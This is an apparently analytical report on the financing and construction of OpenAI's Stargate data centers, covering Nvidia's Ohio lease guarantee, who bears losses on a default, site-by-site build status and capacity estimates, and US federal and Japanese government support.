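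Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* asks whether the Ohio deal is circular financing and answers, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It compares the deal to reserving memory and manufacturing capacity from Nvidia's suppliers years ahead. Nvidia reserves land and power too, because they have become scarce.

This reply avoids the main criticism. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) pointed out that the dispute was about whose credit made it possible to finance the lease, since everyone already knew OpenAI would pay the rent. Nvidia answered this in the same post by saying that AI labs are growing faster than their "balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support".

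Demand can be real even when a supplier finances it. Car makers lend to car buyers, most of whom really want a car. OpenAI's customers pay it tens of billions of dollars a year, and most of that comes from customers who aren't part of these financing deals. But OpenAI has promised to spend far more than its customers now pay. If customer spending doesn't catch up, the suppliers will have funded part of their own sales.

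### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

The most important of these deals is the guarantee that Nvidia, a chip supplier, gave for the campus in Pike County, Ohio, because it shows in detail who has agreed to bear the losses if OpenAI fails. A government could have given the same kind of guarantee, an idea OpenAI raised and then disowned in November 2025.

#### What Nvidia promised

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee roughly $250 billion, with separate talks about financing $350 billion of chips. Investors disliked the idea. The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt for five years rose from $40,000 to $82,000, according to a fund manager's figures in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. By 14 August the proposed guarantee had fallen below $120 billion, and three days later the companies signed at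 $105 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of the reduction came from covering less of the site. The July version covered the whole campus, about 8 GW of IT capacity, while the signed one covers 4.25 GW. The amount per gigawatt fell only from about $31 billion to $25 billion. Nvidia has an option to extend its support to most or all of the rest of the campus.

Nvidia has signed a guarantee that, by the company's own description, covers a residual value for SB Energy's data centers and defined portions of the lease and power payments, but not the full cost of the site. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares this to a car lease in which a third party promises that the car will still be worth a certain amount if the driver stops paying. Here the data centers are the car and OpenAI is the driver. The headline slightly oversimplifies the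 deal, since the guarantee also covers part of the lease payments.

Nvidia set out the main terms in two SEC filings that August. It may have to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease as a result, or if OpenAI fails to make payments due under a lease. The $105 billion is the most Nvidia can owe on its guaranteed values across all nine phases of the first 4.25 GW. Each phase has its own guarantee, which takes effect when that phase's lease begins. The first guarantee should take effect in 2028.

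Nvidia's guarantee for a phase ends after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI terminates the lease under its terms or earns a satisfactory credit rating. The rating condition suggests that the guarantee is mainly there to make up for OpenAI's insufficient credit. OpenAI's rating wouldn't matter much if Nvidia were mainly insuring the buildings against a fall in value.

#### What happens after a default

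If OpenAI misses a payment, SB Energy must notify Nvidia before billing it, and Nvidia may make the payment on OpenAI's behalf to keep the lease in force. If Nvidia doesn't, it can take over the lease, have SB Energy find another tenant, start a sale, or let the lease end. It can also postpone the decision for up to a year while it covers certain costs. Meanwhile, SB Energy must pursue the tenant's parent company, which has also guaranteed the lease, and claim on the tenant's insurance.

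If a new lease or a sale brings in less than the guaranteed value, Nvidia pays the difference. It redacted the exact formula from the published contract, but Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* gives the general rule, which together with the cap comes to:

**Payment = the smaller of the cap and (guaranteed value − value recovered), and never below zero.**

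Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single building has a guaranteed value of $12 billion and Nvidia's cap for it is $10 billion.

| What happens to the building | Value recovered | Shortfall | Nvidia pays | Part of the guaranteed value nobody covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new tenant pays a higher rent | $13 billion | None | $0 | $0 |
| A new tenant pays a lower rent | $8 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $0 |
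| No tenant comes, and SB Energy sells cheaply | $1 billion | $11 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |

In the last case, SB Energy and its lenders bear the final $1 billion, plus anything they spent on the building above its guaranteed value. The real contract can also make Nvidia responsible for some costs still due under the lease. Nvidia has not published the schedule that sets the guaranteed values, so outsiders can't estimate the likely loss, although they know the largest possible one.

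OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays, but Nvidia pays only if OpenAI is insolvent or has failed to pay its rent. State of AI calls the arrangement a loop because OpenAI would owe the money when it was least able to pay. Nvidia could still get some money back if OpenAI misses payments but later recovers, or if there is money left for creditors in bankruptcy.

#### Would another tenant come?

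Nvidia argues that it could find another cloud company, AI lab or large business to take the space, because many companies can use its chips. State of AI objects that if OpenAI collapsed, demand for AI computing would probably be weak and lenders nervous. Nvidia would then need a tenant for 4.25 GW in rural Ohio, and nobody has ever had to re-let a campus of this kind.

Which of them is right depends on why OpenAI fails. If a rival takes its customers, that rival will need computing capacity and may want a finished campus with power. If customers want less AI than expected, every lab will have space to spare, and Nvidia could owe close to the maximum under its guarantee. Nvidia's risk therefore depends much more on demand for AI across the industry than on OpenAI's own success.

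The guarantee is also a good bet for Nvidia if the campus opens as planned, because Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems there would bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At the 75% gross margin it reported for the quarter to July 2026, that would leave $112 billion to $150 billion before other expenses, more than the guarantee's entire cap. But if Nvidia also lent OpenAI the money for those chips, as it discussed doing in July, it could lose both the loan and the guarantee payment.

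In return for the guarantee, Nvidia becomes the exclusive supplier of AI computing at the site, with limited exceptions. Nvidia (2026) announced that it is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI will therefore decide what to run in Ohio but has given up most of its freedom to choose the chips. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease or start looking for the next tenant, and the guarantee gives the president no comparable right.

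### Who loses if OpenAI cannot pay

The order of losses is different at the two sites because different companies stand behind the rent.

| | Abilene | Ohio, first 4.25 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Who is waiting for OpenAI's money | Oracle | SB Energy |
| Who covers the missing rent or value | Oracle, which still owes rent on its own lease | Nvidia, up to the cap, for finished buildings |
| Whose equity is at risk after that | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | SB Energy's shareholders, including SoftBank, Nvidia and OpenAI |
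| Who loses after the equity is gone | JPMorgan and any other lenders | The project's lenders |
| Who is left with the chips | Probably Oracle | Whoever finances them, on terms not yet public |

OpenAI's shareholders would lose money in both cases. They include SoftBank and Nvidia, so the table understates what those two companies have at stake.

Lenders to the Ohio campus are least protected during construction. Nvidia owes nothing under its guarantee of a building's value until the building is ready for use. If OpenAI failed in 2027, SB Energy and the construction lenders would be left with unfinished buildings and no paying tenant. They could finish the buildings and then claim on the guarantee, or agree with Nvidia to abandon the project, which would end the guarantee. The rest of the campus has no guarantee unless Nvidia uses its option.

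### The position at the end of 2026

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This is an informal figure that extends a short period's revenue over a year. Revenue at that rate would be less than the $60 billion a year that the Oracle contract would cost on average, before OpenAI pays Microsoft, SB Energy or its own staff.

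OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Its operating loss for the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last about three years at this year's rate. But the rate will probably rise, because the Oracle contract starts in 2027 and rent in Ohio starts in 2028. By then, OpenAI will need either much more revenue or more investors.

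New investors have been slower to commit. Huxiu reported that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. Its rival Anthropic raised $81 billion that month in the largest stock-market listing ever. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. For now, OpenAI's problem looks more like competition than a collapse in demand for AI, which is better for Nvidia and anyone else who might have to find a new tenant.

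Nvidia's own sales support that reading. Its revenue more than doubled to $116 billion in the quarter it reported in November, and it raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had championed the Ohio deal, resigned over a personal scandal days before those results, but his departure doesn't release Nvidia from the guarantee. Strong chip sales are only partial reassurance, since some of Nvidia's customers are paying with borrowed money or with money from Nvidia itself.

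Stock-market investors have become less confident. On 4 December 2026, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and CoreWeave's fell 12%. Forlini attributed part of the decline to Huang's testimony before a Senate committee the day before.

Falls like these can slow construction even if OpenAI pays every bill, because so much of the money comes from shares. OpenAI sells its shares to cover its losses, SoftBank borrows against shares it holds, and Oracle planned to raise about half of its 2026 funding by issuing shares. OpenAI's warrants for AMD stock lose value when AMD's share price drops. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, the year its payments to Oracle under the $300 billion contract are due to begin.

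## How much has been built in the United States

OpenAI is using one large Stargate campus in the United States, in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings there were running by November 2026, with 824 MW of IT capacity. Construction at the other American sites is unfinished or has not begun.

Three figures for Stargate's capacity appeared within two weeks in April 2026. The largest is fifty times the smallest, but they don't contradict one another because they measure different things. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the planned capacity of seven sites at more than 9 GW. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene. On April 29, OpenAI announced that it had secured more than 10 GW, a figure that counts capacity under contract.

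### The stages of a project

A data center passes through roughly five stages:

1. Announced. A company names a place and a size. It may not yet have a design, a lender or a tenant.
2. Contracted. A customer has signed for the computing capacity, or a developer has signed for the electricity.
3. Under construction. Crews are clearing land or putting up buildings. In late 2025 Crusoe announced that it had "topped off" the eighth building at Abilene, which, as The Information explained, meant only that the last structural frame was up.
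4. Supplied with power. A substation or an on-site plant can feed the building, and the cooling works.
5. Chips running. The computers are installed and the customer is using them. Oracle describes such capacity as "delivered".

The order of the stages can vary. In Georgia, for example, OpenAI is arranging its electricity before it has settled the design. But only the last stage provides compute, and a project can stall or shrink before reaching it. A total that combines projects at different stages, or doesn't specify the stage, therefore doesn't show how much AI the sites can train or run.

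Capacity figures are also hard to compare because some developers publish a site's total power and others publish only its IT capacity. Vantage lists the campus it is building in Shackelford County, Texas, at 1.4 GW of IT capacity, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of total power.

### The sites, one by one

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new sites in a joint statement on 23 September 2025, after reviewing more than 300 proposals from over 30 states (SoftBank, 2025). Oracle was to develop three of the sites, in Shackelford County, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, and an unnamed place in the Midwest. SoftBank and OpenAI were to develop the other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Oracle announce Stargate data center site in Wisconsin* identifies the Midwestern site as Port Washington, Wisconsin.

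A Michigan site followed in October 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI announced Project Camellia in Georgia, and in August it joined the Pike County campus in Ohio, where construction is due to run through 2032.

The table leaves out Pike County. The figures come from Epoch AI's site records, except Georgia's, which come from OpenAI. Completion dates are estimates.

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned IT capacity | Running | Start and finish | Stage |
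|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 824 MW | 824 MW (Oracle has confirmed 618 MW) | May 2024 to November 2026 | Chips running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 1,400 MW | None | August 2025 to November 2028 | Under construction |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 857 MW | None | September 2025 to end of 2028 | Under construction |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 1,750 MW | None | October 2025 to end of 2028 | Under construction |
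| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 902 MW | None | January 2026 to end of 2028 | Under construction |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 988 MW | None | December 2025 to end of 2028 | Under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank, with Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 300 MW of total power | None | Late 2025, finish unknown | Some land cleared |
| Effingham County, Georgia (Camellia) | OpenAI | Not yet public | 3,200 MW of total power | None | Power arrives 2028 to 2032 | Announced |

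The first six sites total about 6.7 GW of IT capacity, of which 12% is running. The share is under 6% when measured in H100-equivalents, because the later sites should get better chips.

The first building at Abilene was running by the end of September 2025 and the second by that December. On 10 September 2026 Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. He added that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. Magouyrk gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimated that they would open in November, based on a comparison of how they looked in March with how an earlier building had looked seven months before it opened.

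Vantage promised to hand over the first of ten buildings at the Shackelford County campus in late 2026, but a Texas building filing puts the end of construction in February 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing equipment, which gives August 2027. Magouyrk's remarks on Oracle's September call fit the later dates, since he described Shackelford as the "next gigawatt-scale campus" and reported no deliveries there.

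In September 2025 the partners wrote that the sites in Milam County and Lordstown could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027. The sites will almost certainly miss that date. In Milam County, the first building had a steel frame and part of a roof in March 2026 and, according to a filing, was due for delivery that October. But in *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, Epoch AI expects the whole campus to be finished only at the end of 2028.

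Lordstown is further behind. SoftBank had called its data center there "on track to be operational next year", but a satellite image from February 2026 showed some cleared land and no large-scale construction. The site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and Foxconn make servers and other data-center equipment.

The New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan sites had no finished buildings when last photographed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* reports structural work but no completed roofs in June 2026. In Wisconsin, two buildings were about half roofed in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. The newest image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* dates from March and shows groundwork for one building, so work there has probably advanced since.

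**Project Camellia** is OpenAI's second attempt to develop its own campus, after lenders turned down its earlier plans. w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) describes four buildings on 1,400 acres. County leaders valued the project at $20 billion. That figure can hardly include the chips, since the campus would cost $96 billion at Epoch AI's typical $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. OpenAI acknowledged in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) that it still had to work out the design, phasing, financing and operating model, so it is too early to say that it will own the campus.

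### The expansion that OpenAI turned down

In September 2025 the partners counted a "potential expansion of 600 megawatts" near the Abilene campus toward their total. By early 2026 the plan was to expand the site from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW.

OpenAI declined the space several weeks before the news became public in March, Anissa Gardizy reported in The Information. Oracle still planned to expand for a different AI customer, but later dropped that plan too. Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site.

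Accounts differ on why OpenAI gave up the capacity. OpenAI said it preferred to put it elsewhere. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), summarizing an article in Data Center Knowledge, attributed the cut to financing difficulties and revised forecasts of demand. Gardizy rejected the idea that demand for AI computing was cooling. OpenAI's other deals support her, because it signed for more than 3 GW between late January and late April and gave up only 0.9 GW at Abilene over the same months. Those deals don't rule out trouble financing the Abilene site.

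### How Epoch AI estimates what is running

Companies rarely publish how many working chips they have at a site, so Epoch AI infers the number from outside evidence. Its *Methodology* describes three main kinds.

Satellite images show when crews clear land, close roofs and install equipment. Air-quality permit applications, which data centers must file for their backup diesel generators, usually list the number and size of the generators. Company statements sometimes give the number of chips or the power per building.

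Cooling equipment connects the pictures to the computing. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and at most modern AI sites the machines that remove it stand outside, where a satellite can photograph them. At Abilene they are rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit removes, given its type, size and number of fans. The calculation is then:

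**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies. The site's total power is the IT power multiplied by a further ratio, usually 1.2 for the largest technology companies and 1.4 for others.

The method worked well on a Google building in Omaha, where seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. It failed on a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a single building. Epoch AI estimates that each IT power figure has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

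Abilene's figures are better supported, because Epoch AI has six sources on the site's power. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings also matches Epoch AI's figure of 103 MW of IT capacity per building.

The dates are harder to get right because a building can look finished while its chips are still arriving. For this reason, Epoch AI's April report mistakenly listed four Abilene buildings as working. Oracle's post five days later implied that only two were. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction, which also moved the date for the last two buildings from July to November.

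Its next estimate, that the third and fourth buildings were running by 23 May, was probably also too early. Magouyrk said that Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That makes about 69,000 from March to May, and 200,000 over the six months. Crusoe has said that each building holds 50,000 chips, so these deliveries are just enough to fill buildings three to six. But if the first two buildings were already full by March, the third and fourth had only 69,000 of their 100,000 chips at the end of May.

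### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico campus will have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028. The steps are short:

1. The site's fuel cells are to supply up to 2.45 GW. Dividing by 1.4 leaves 1.75 GW of IT capacity.
2. From that much power, Epoch AI expects the chips of late 2028 to perform 1.01 × 10²² operations per second at 8-bit precision, the low numerical precision common in AI training.
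3. One H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second.
4. Dividing the second number by the third gives about 5.1 million.

The campus would have 2.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT capacity, compared with 1.2 million at Abilene. With Abilene's chips, the same buildings and power would provide only about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in total. More than half of the projected computing capacity therefore depends on better chips being available by 2028 and on Oracle getting them.

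### Whether the partners "secured" 10 GW

In January 2025, Stargate pledged to invest $500 billion over four years. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* described the pledge that July as $500 billion for 10 GW. In September the three partners wrote that they were on "a clear path to securing" all of it by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule.

They didn't define "securing", and the nearly 7 GW they counted that day was "planned capacity". At the end of October, the Michigan site raised the totals to more than 8 GW and $450 billion, according to Techzine's *OpenAI and Oracle aim for 1 gigawatt+ Stargate data center*.

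OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on 29 April, four months after the deadline, reported that the company had passed 10 GW, "with more than 3GW added in the last 90 days alone". Subtracting those additions leaves roughly 7 GW at the end of January, unless the April total was well above 10 GW. By OpenAI's own count, then, the partners missed the target set in September. The April post instead measured progress against a 2029 deadline, which put OpenAI years ahead of schedule.

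Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) clarified that the 10 GW consisted of signed contracts. "Secured" therefore meant that OpenAI had promised to pay for the capacity and suppliers had promised to provide it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* adds that 2 GW of the recent additions came from Amazon, which was not one of the September partners.

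Far less was running in late 2026. Abilene's 824 MW of IT capacity corresponds to about 1.2 GW of total power, or 12% of 10 GW. OpenAI also rents capacity from CoreWeave, Amazon and others, so this figure doesn't cover all of its compute. The 12% is also a minimum, because some of the rented capacity may already be running and count toward the 10 GW.

The $500 billion is harder to check, because OpenAI gave no dollar total in April. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion and that the first six sites in the table would cost about $255 billion when complete. Even if all six open on time, the partners will need Georgia, Pike County or other projects to reach the sum they announced at the White House.

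### What slows construction

Electricity causes most of the known delays. Between 2022 and 2024, the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Ellison had spoken of twenty buildings at Abilene, but The Information reported that the Texas grid operator can supply only eight until it has new transmission lines.

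Stargate's developers are therefore building power plants of their own, 6.8 GW of them by Cleanview's count. They have run into several shortages:

- Buyers wait up to seven years for the large, efficient gas turbines that power companies use. Crusoe bought 29 smaller ones derived from jet engines instead. Other developers had the same idea, and by late 2025 the makers of small turbines had almost sold out until 2028.
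- Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines for Shackelford County, which will run entirely off the grid.
- Transformers, which adjust the voltage before electricity enters a building, were so scarce that an OpenAI manager told The Information the company had almost considered assembling its own.

A private plant can also be unreliable and expensive. During its first winter, Abilene went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Crusoe's chief executive has put the cost of its buildings and gas plants at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips, compared with a typical $9 billion to $11 billion for a building and its electrical supply.

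The New Mexico campus is to generate power on site with gas-powered fuel cells, a technology that had mostly served sites of a few megawatts. The gas pipeline has been delayed to 2027 after the state land commissioner twice blocked its route, according to Darth Sahara's (2026) *Oracle отложила строительство газопровода для крупнейшего дата-центра стоимостью $165 миллиардов* on the Russian technology site iXBT. Wheatley reported that energy delays led Oracle to send the developer a force majeure notice. Epoch AI's date of late 2028 already adds a year to the date in a stormwater permit.

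Labor and chip supply have slowed construction less so far. Thousands of people worked around the clock on Abilene's first two buildings and finished them in a year, the fastest time Cleanview has measured. Skilled workers could become scarcer because five more campuses are due to finish within about two months of one another in late 2028. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 chips to its AI customers in the summer of 2026, so chip supply was not delaying Abilene by then. The later campuses depend on newer Nvidia models, the first of which Oracle expected to deliver that autumn.

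Trump promised in January 2025 to make on-site generation easy. Crusoe had applied for a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene five months before the White House event, and Texas approved it in six days, so permission was not the obstacle there. The later shortages were of machines, and a president's approval of a project doesn't reduce a turbine maker's backlog.

Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is a useful comparison because work began at about the same time as at Abilene and the site uses grid power. Cleanview found that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much, and concluded that grid power had been faster than jet engines, which is fair as far as power goes. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle still had more IT capacity in late November, with 1,037 MW, but Abilene had more compute, at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents against 818,000. Abilene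 was not slow by industry standards, since it took about two and a half years to pass 1 GW of total power, at the upper end of the median range Epoch AI gives for such sites. It was late mainly against its own schedule, which had all eight buildings working by mid-2026.

### Why OpenAI looked for small sites

In September 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was looking for data centers of 20 to 30 MW in the Nordic countries, and one person familiar with the matter described similar talks in the United States. Anthropic was looking for data centers of the same size in Britain and the Nordics. *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account.

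The main attraction of small projects was speed. A company can start using a few spare megawatts at a site that already has electricity long before a new gigawatt campus opens. Small projects also get power more easily, investors told Bisnow, because developers can take over the electricity supply of a former steel mill or factory, and utilities swamped with huge requests find small ones simpler to connect.

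The kind of computing AI companies need is also changing. Training a large model usually requires many chips working closely together in one place. Answering users' questions, known as inference, consists of separate requests that different sites can handle. The property company JLL estimates that inference made up 9% of the world's data-center workload in 2025 and training made up 14%. By 2030, it expects inference to reach 37% and training to fall to 13%.

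*OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) presented the small sites as extra capacity while the gigawatt projects lag. OpenAI told CNBC only that it was building a varied portfolio and that different workloads need different infrastructure. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI is not retreating from large campuses. A 30 MW site with chips like Abilene's would hold about 37,000 H100-equivalents, so OpenAI would need 28 such sites to match Abilene. It had also signed up for the much larger campus in Pike County only a month earlier.

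## What the federal government contributed

Most of the federal help that Stargate's developers could use was open to any company planning a large AI data center. The main exception is OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio. The government is leasing out its own land there, and the president chose a $33 billion gas plant, planned to power the campus, as a project for Japan to fund. The announced terms cover land, permits and electricity, and make OpenAI responsible for the computers.

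### The energy emergency

The day before the Stargate event, Trump declared an energy emergency and ordered agencies to find and use any emergency powers they already had to speed up energy projects. The order created no new powers and offered no money (Federal Register, 2025).

Its most practical provisions concern permits and endangered species reviews, two common causes of delay. Builders need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill in wetlands or streams, and the Corps has a quicker procedure for emergencies. Trump told agencies to use that procedure as fully as the law allows. He gave a similar instruction on endangered species, where emergency rules let an agency act first and complete the formal review afterwards.

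The order defines energy as oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals. It leaves out wind and sunlight. It also leaves out data centers, so a developer could cite the emergency to get a gas plant or a pipeline approved faster, but not the data center next to it.

Any energy developer can do this, whoever its customers are. The law firm Jones Day advised in *Energy Projects Could Get Quicker Wetland and Endangered Species Approvals* (2025) that both pending and new projects could use the emergency powers. Trump extended the emergency in January 2026 with the notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026).

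There is little sign that Stargate needed the executive order declaring the emergency. Texas approved the gas plant at Abilene before the order was issued. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) links the Ohio project to three other executive orders but not to this one. Agencies may still have used the order, since they can apply an emergency procedure without announcing it.

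### Permits for data centers

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 MW of electrical load, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Campuses like Abilene and Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic easily meet the first two criteria.

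Part of the order concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions before taking them. Trump asked for new categories of data-center work that would skip the full study. He also set a presumption that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government substantial control over the project. Under that presumption, the government could lend $4 billion toward a $10 billion campus without the loan itself triggering a review.

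The order offered more financial support than Trump had at the White House. It told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to provide financial support for qualifying projects, which "could include loans and ..." (promises to buy what a project produces). The order therefore allowed for loan guarantees before a dispute over guarantees broke out that November.

The most useful provision for large sites may be easier entry to FAST-41, a program Congress created in 2015 for big infrastructure projects. A federal council draws up and publishes one timetable for all the agencies that must approve a project, so anyone can see which agency is late. Data Center Frontier explained that FAST-41 does not waive any environmental law or guarantee approval.

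The Pike County campus entered the program in June 2026. According to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026), it was the first project in the high-performance computing category, eleven months after Trump's order. Uptake was probably slow because a campus on dry private land may need few federal permits, so faster federal reviews mostly help sites with wetlands, government property or interstate pipelines. The Pike County site has wetlands and government property, and its gas plant needs a pipeline.

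### Federal land

The July order also revoked Biden's order on federal land, which Trump had promised at the Stargate event to leave in place. But he kept the main idea and told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer sites.

Biden had instructed the Energy Department to find land it could lease to AI companies, and in April 2025, with his order still in force, the department offered 16 sites. The Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) credits two of Trump's orders for the offer instead. The sites already had some energy infrastructure, and the department wanted data centers running on them by the end of 2027. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race for AI "the next Manhattan project" in a statement inviting private developers to build on government land.

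OK Energy Today's *Government identifies more data center sites* (2025) reproduced the government's list of possible data center sites, which included the former uranium plant in Pike County. But in July 2025 the Department of Energy chose to go forward with four others: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It then asked for proposals for each, due between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

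Other companies could also get federal land. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a 1 GW data center. The agency said it chose Amentum through a competitive request for proposals (NNSA, 2026).

SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy got its land in Ohio differently. The Energy Department announced that lease in March 2026 as part of a partnership, and its announcements don't mention a competition. Trump's July order allows for this. It directs the Defense Department to lease military land competitively, and the Interior and Energy departments to consult the Commerce Department about which companies should receive their sites.

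### Tariffs

Trump helped with permits, but his trade policy threatened to raise construction costs. In April 2025 he announced new tariffs on nearly every major trading partner, and data center developers import much of their equipment. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that spring that tariffs could add 5% to 15% to the cost of building a data center. Applied to the $15 billion that developers raised for Abilene's eight buildings, that would be $750 million to $2.25 billion. Uncertainty over the tariffs also complicated SoftBank's early talks with lenders.

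The administration exempted the most expensive items, servers and most chips, from the new tariffs within days. When it put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips in January 2026, it exempted those for American data centers. Steel, aluminum and copper, which go into the buildings and their electrical equipment, became more expensive. The same tariffs and exemptions applied to OpenAI's rivals, so tariffs raised Stargate's costs without putting it at much of a disadvantage.

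The tariffs also gave Trump something to bargain with. Japan made a deal to get a lower rate, and money from that deal is now supposed to pay for the power plant in Pike County.

### How the agreement with Japan works

In July 2025 Japan agreed to put $550 billion into American projects, and the United States agreed to a tariff of 15% on Japanese goods. Officials signed the detailed terms that September in a *Memorandum of Understanding* between the governments of Japan and the United States. A project passes through these steps:

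1. A consultation committee, with members from both countries, gives its views on strategy and law.
2. An investment committee recommends the project. The US commerce secretary chairs it.
3. The president selects projects from those the committee has recommended.
4. Japan has at least 45 business days, or about nine weeks, to send the money. It may refuse, but has to consult the United States first.
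5. The United States sets up a separate company for the investment and manages it.

The investment committee is a limited check on the president. The commerce secretary, whom the president appoints, will choose its other members, according to Chou's analysis for the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Japan's representatives sit on the consultation committee, where they can advise on projects but not vote them down.

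Japan's real protection is its right to refuse, but if it did, it would lose the interest on its investments until the United States had received extra income equal to the amount withheld. The president could also raise tariffs on Japanese goods to any rate he chose, under what The Japan Times called a "boomerang" clause.

#### Dividing the income

The two governments split a project's income equally until each has received a set amount. After that, the United States takes 90% and Japan 10%. Like a loan payment, the set amount consists of interest on the money Japan has not yet recovered, plus the original sum divided by 20 or by the project's expected life in years, whichever is smaller.

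Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the Ohio gas plant. At a hypothetical interest rate of 5%, and ignoring taxes, the repayment of principal in the first full year would be $33.3 billion ÷ 20, or about $1.67 billion, and the interest would be about the same. The set amount would therefore be about $3.33 billion for each country.

| Income to divide that year | Japan receives | The United States receives | Result for Japan |
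|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1.33 billion short, carried forward |
| $6.66 billion | $3.33 billion | $3.33 billion | Paid exactly on schedule |
| $10 billion | $3.66 billion | $6.34 billion | Paid, with a small share of the surplus |

Japan provides the money, but the United States receives at least half the income in every case. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis concluded that Japan is in effect making a loan rather than buying an investment, according to *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026). The loan is risky because Japan is repaid only if the project earns enough, and half of each dollar goes to the United States before Japan has recovered its costs.

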